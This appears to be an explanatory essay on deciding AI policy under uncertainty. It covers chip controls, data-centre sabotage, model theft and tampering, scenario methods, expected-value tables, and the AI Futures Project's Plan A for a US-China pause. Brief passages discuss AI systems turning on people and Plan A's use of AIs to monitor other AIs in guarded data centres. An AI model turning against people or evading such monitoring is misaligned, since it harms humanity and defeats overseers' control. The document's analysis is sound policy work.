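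Protection against tampering is useful even if only a few companies have it. If spies had planted flaws in seven of ten companies' models, the three sound ones would be extremely valuable. Karnofsky has therefore been considering whether companies should focus more on preventing tampering and less on preventing theft. Preventing tampering would also weaken MAIM, but he doubts that fear of tampering would restrain anyone for long. Two governments that both suspected sabotage might go ahead anyway, because each feared the other would.

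Security and chip controls mostly reinforce each other. A stolen model still needs chips to run, so if China had a fifth of America's compute, it could run only about a fifth as many copies of a stolen AI research model as America could. Good security makes the controls more valuable, because China can't make up for a shortage of chips by copying American models.

American officials could defend each measure as a precaution, but Chinese planners would see them together, as the actions of a rival that guards its own AI, prepares to attack China's, withholds chips and gathers its best researchers into a state project. Leicht notes in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that MAIM assumes national security agencies will soon take a leading role in AI. If governments plan for this, they may help bring it about.

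### Written scenarios and war games

Marsh tests policies with a method he calls scenario scrutiny. An analyst writes out what companies and governments would do over several years, adds the policy, and works through everyone's reactions. The analyst can then change an assumption, such as how cautious the president is, and work through the scenario again. This can reveal problems that a list of pros and cons would miss.

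In its latest scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI became better than the best human programmers. While planning it, the team realised that much of the technology needed to verify such a pause did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and gave verification higher priority in its real-world recommendations.

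A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario depends on ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, all ten have only an 11% chance of happening. Authors leave things out too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario objected that the US government never takes over the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives to do so. CFG, a European think tank, asked independent experts to comment on its AI scenarios as it developed them. That should catch some omissions, unless the experts share CFG's assumptions.

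In tabletop exercises, other players can try to defeat a policy, but the results vary a lot. In the games Abecassis described, covert sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either, while in the one Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly went to war. Such games are useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, but they are a poor guide to how likely those moves are. To learn whether a policy helps or harms, organisers would need to play the same game many times both with and without it.

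### Averaging over possible worlds

Analysts can also average a policy's effect over several possible worlds, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a tighter chip rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if companies race and by 4 points if governments race, but raises it by 8 points if a deal with China is possible, because the rule makes the deal less likely. Two analysts might accept these invented figures but disagree about how likely each world is.

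| Possible world | Change in risk | First analyst's probability | Contribution | Second analyst's probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Governments race | −4 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| A deal is possible | +8 | 0.15 | +1.20 | 0.25 | +2.00 |
| Overall | | 1.00 | −0.40 | 1.00 | +0.65 |

The first analyst should support the measure and the second should oppose it, although their probabilities for each of the three worlds differ by no more than ten percentage points. If the first analyst kept the same ratio between the probabilities of the two kinds of race, the measure would break even at a 19% chance that a deal is possible. With the first analyst's original probabilities, the measure would become harmful if the damage to a possible deal were 11 points instead of 8.

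The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, which is mostly below that break-even point. But that is the chance that a deal actually happens, and the chance that one is possible must be higher.

The calculation shows that the two analysts disagree mostly about how willing China is to make a deal, though it can't settle the argument. They could refine their estimates of how much the measure helps in a race between companies and still disagree.

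### Keeping options open

If the odds are so uncertain, a government might do better to prepare for several possible futures. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that it should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but acquire the expertise, information and flexible legal powers it needs to regulate well later. They reject leaving AI entirely to the market, because governments need years to acquire them. They also distrust strict early rules, because regulators are bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

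Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on such preparations, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify the expense. This reasoning makes sense for training inspectors, where the worst likely result is wasted money, but not for a measure that could make a catastrophe more likely. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive policies.

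The invented example shows how valuable better information could be. If the government could find out whether it was in a race before deciding, it would adopt the measure only if it was. On the first analyst's probabilities, this would lower the risk by 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.4 from adopting the measure immediately. Waiting would be worthwhile unless the delay destroyed more than three quarters of the benefit. A delay is more likely to destroy that much of the benefit with secure data centres, which take years to build, than with a chip rule that can take effect within days.

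Karnofsky is sceptical about giving the government more options, because the people who create an option don't control who uses it. A law that let the US government pool the companies' chips might help a careful president slow AI development, or a reckless one race ahead. Marsh prefers preparations for a deal, such as a chip registry, because he expects them to do little harm under any of Plans A to D. They still carry some risk, since a stolen registry could help an attacker choose targets.

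### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how a deal might work. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes the US government makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests, even if that means trying to undermine the plan.

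Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a summary of their podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report the plan's four principles:

- **Buy time.** AI research continues, but without an intelligence explosion.
- **Publish the research.** Developers disclose how they train their models and what values they give them, though customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread the technology.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly.
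- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute.

Astral Codex Ten describes how the deal would proceed:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them.
2. They find existing chips from sales records and electricity use. The authors expect to locate 98.5% of them.
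3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
5. For the next several years these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries.
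6. Around 2040, if the governments are certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them control over a few critical decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that.

Plan A largely removes the conflict between security and visibility. The guarded data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, but the research would be public and foreign inspectors could visit. Under a deal, these data centres could reassure China, even though much the same buildings would alarm it during a race.

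In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research might lead someone to discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case inspecting large data centres would offer no protection. The critic wanted to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The author also conceded that Plan S, which would shut AI development down, might be better than Plan A.

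Another weak point is the calculation that a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain about them. If such a project could succeed in five years, a ten-year pause would favour whichever country cheated.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If the risk without Plan A is 50%, raising the chance of Plan A by three percentage points lowers the overall risk by about one point. A policy that otherwise lowered the risk by one point would do no good if it also made Plan A three points less likely. Someone who put the risk without Plan A at only 20% could accept the same policy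 even if it made Plan A up to 20 points less likely. This helps explain why people who are more pessimistic about a race are also more suspicious of policies meant to win it.

The group still has no settled view on export controls. Rodriguez and Cox's list of near-term policies from the interview includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", presumably because weakly enforced controls encourage smuggling without denying China many chips. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing the Americans would slow them too.

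### Analysts who are more confident

Some analysts are much surer than others that particular measures would help. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAIM with the unregulated sabotage they expect otherwise, which makes it look like an improvement, but it looks dangerous compared with a world in which neither government had yet thought of attacking data centres.

Amodei is confident about chip controls because he expects very powerful AI soon, which leaves little time for the controls to backfire by strengthening Chinese industry. Ruling out a deal could similarly make an analyst more confident in a policy. In the invented example, an analyst who did so and kept the first analyst's ratio between the two kinds of race would expect the measure to lower the risk by almost two points. These views may be right, but they depend more on assumptions about the future than on better evidence about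 the policies.

Barnett and Scher, researchers at MIRI, oppose any form of racing because they consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every scenario they examined except a coordinated halt. They want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. Anyone who shares their view would judge chip controls mainly by whether they made a halt easier to enforce, rather than by how many months they added to the American lead.

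An off switch could also help people who think a halt is unnecessary today, since they may change their minds. But Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. They think the safety research needed before a halt could end might take decades. AI Futures warns that an agreement might not survive that long, and that the race would be faster than before once it collapsed. A halt could therefore backfire too, unless it also limited how many chips countries accumulated in the meantime.

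### Karnofsky's doubts about safety work

Karnofsky thinks almost any work on AI might do harm, including research to stop models from deceiving people. A promising method might distract researchers from a better one or give companies false confidence. Even if the method worked and reduced the danger of AI taking over, a small group might use the obedient AI to seize power, which also worries him.

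In the interview, recorded in July 2025, he was asked whether someone choosing a project could be 60% confident that it would do more good than harm, or only 51%. For work meant to improve the very long-run future, he said the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. He continues to work on AI because he thinks the average benefit is worth the uncertainty.

Karnofsky's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, points out that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. Karnofsky's doubt about everyone's impact is convenient for him because his employer is accused of speeding up the AI race, though he applies the same doubt to his own work.

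Wiblin suggested that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because the good and bad effects of many projects partly cancel out. If each project had a 51% chance of helping, and all the effects were independent and equally large, there would be about a 54% chance that more projects helped than harmed among 100 projects. With 10,000 projects, the chance would be about 98%.

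This offers little reassurance to a government choosing among the disputed policies, because the United States has only one set of export controls and would have only one national AI project. A single misjudgement about China could also make several of the policies fail together.

### Doing nothing is also a gamble

Uncertainty about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk is not in itself a reason to reject it, because the effect of rejecting it is also uncertain. By the first analyst's figures, rejecting the measure leaves the risk 0.4 points higher than adopting it. Conditions also keep changing without the policy, as China makes more of its own chips, spies keep trying to steal models, and companies automate more of their research.

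A better reason for caution is that a government can often adopt a measure later but can't undo an attack. American sabotage would also provoke reactions from China that American restraint would not. But waiting can close off choices too. Marsh expects a US-China deal to become harder to verify with each year of delay.

Caution is also wise when several groups can each act alone. Suppose five agencies could each sabotage a Chinese data centre, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that sabotage would help. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It applies to secret operations much more than to an act of Congress, which needs many people to agree.

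### Can anyone estimate the long-run effects?

One philosophical objection is that nobody can estimate a policy's effects over centuries, which may matter more than anything people can foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that people can often ignore these unknown effects. Helping a stranger across a road might change who is born centuries later, but there is no particular reason to expect the change to be bad rather than good.

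She is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. The disputed AI policies fit this description well. Chip controls could plausibly give safety researchers more time, but they could also plausibly prevent an agreement that would have provided that time.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If the chance of a deal is anywhere from the first analyst's 15% to the second's 25%, the measure's effect could range from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.65. Some philosophers conclude that either choice is then reasonable. The range reflects the uncertainty in the evidence, but it doesn't help a president decide.

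A more useful response is that some effects don't fade with time. Human extinction or a permanent dictatorship would still matter in a thousand years, so a policy's effect on those dangers in the next few decades gives some evidence of its effect on the distant future. This reasoning assumes that the future it protects would be good. Karnofsky is not certain of that, since people might use well-controlled AI to impose bad values for ever.

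He also notes that cluelessness arises outside AI. Someone who judged malaria nets by their effects on all future generations would be almost as unsure whether they did good. *A simple argument for trying less hard* suggests that people trying to improve the long-run future should put in less effort, because they are less sure than health charities are that their work helps. Governments can't avoid the problem by doing less, because letting companies sell chips freely is also a decision with long-run effects.

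Wiblin prefers to ask whether people 20 to 50 years from now will be glad of a policy. By that standard, he thinks some work, such as improving security, has about a 60% chance of helping if it makes any difference. Karnofsky accepts that such odds are more reasonable when the aim is narrower. China's reaction is still hard to predict over this shorter period, but governments can learn something about it by negotiating.
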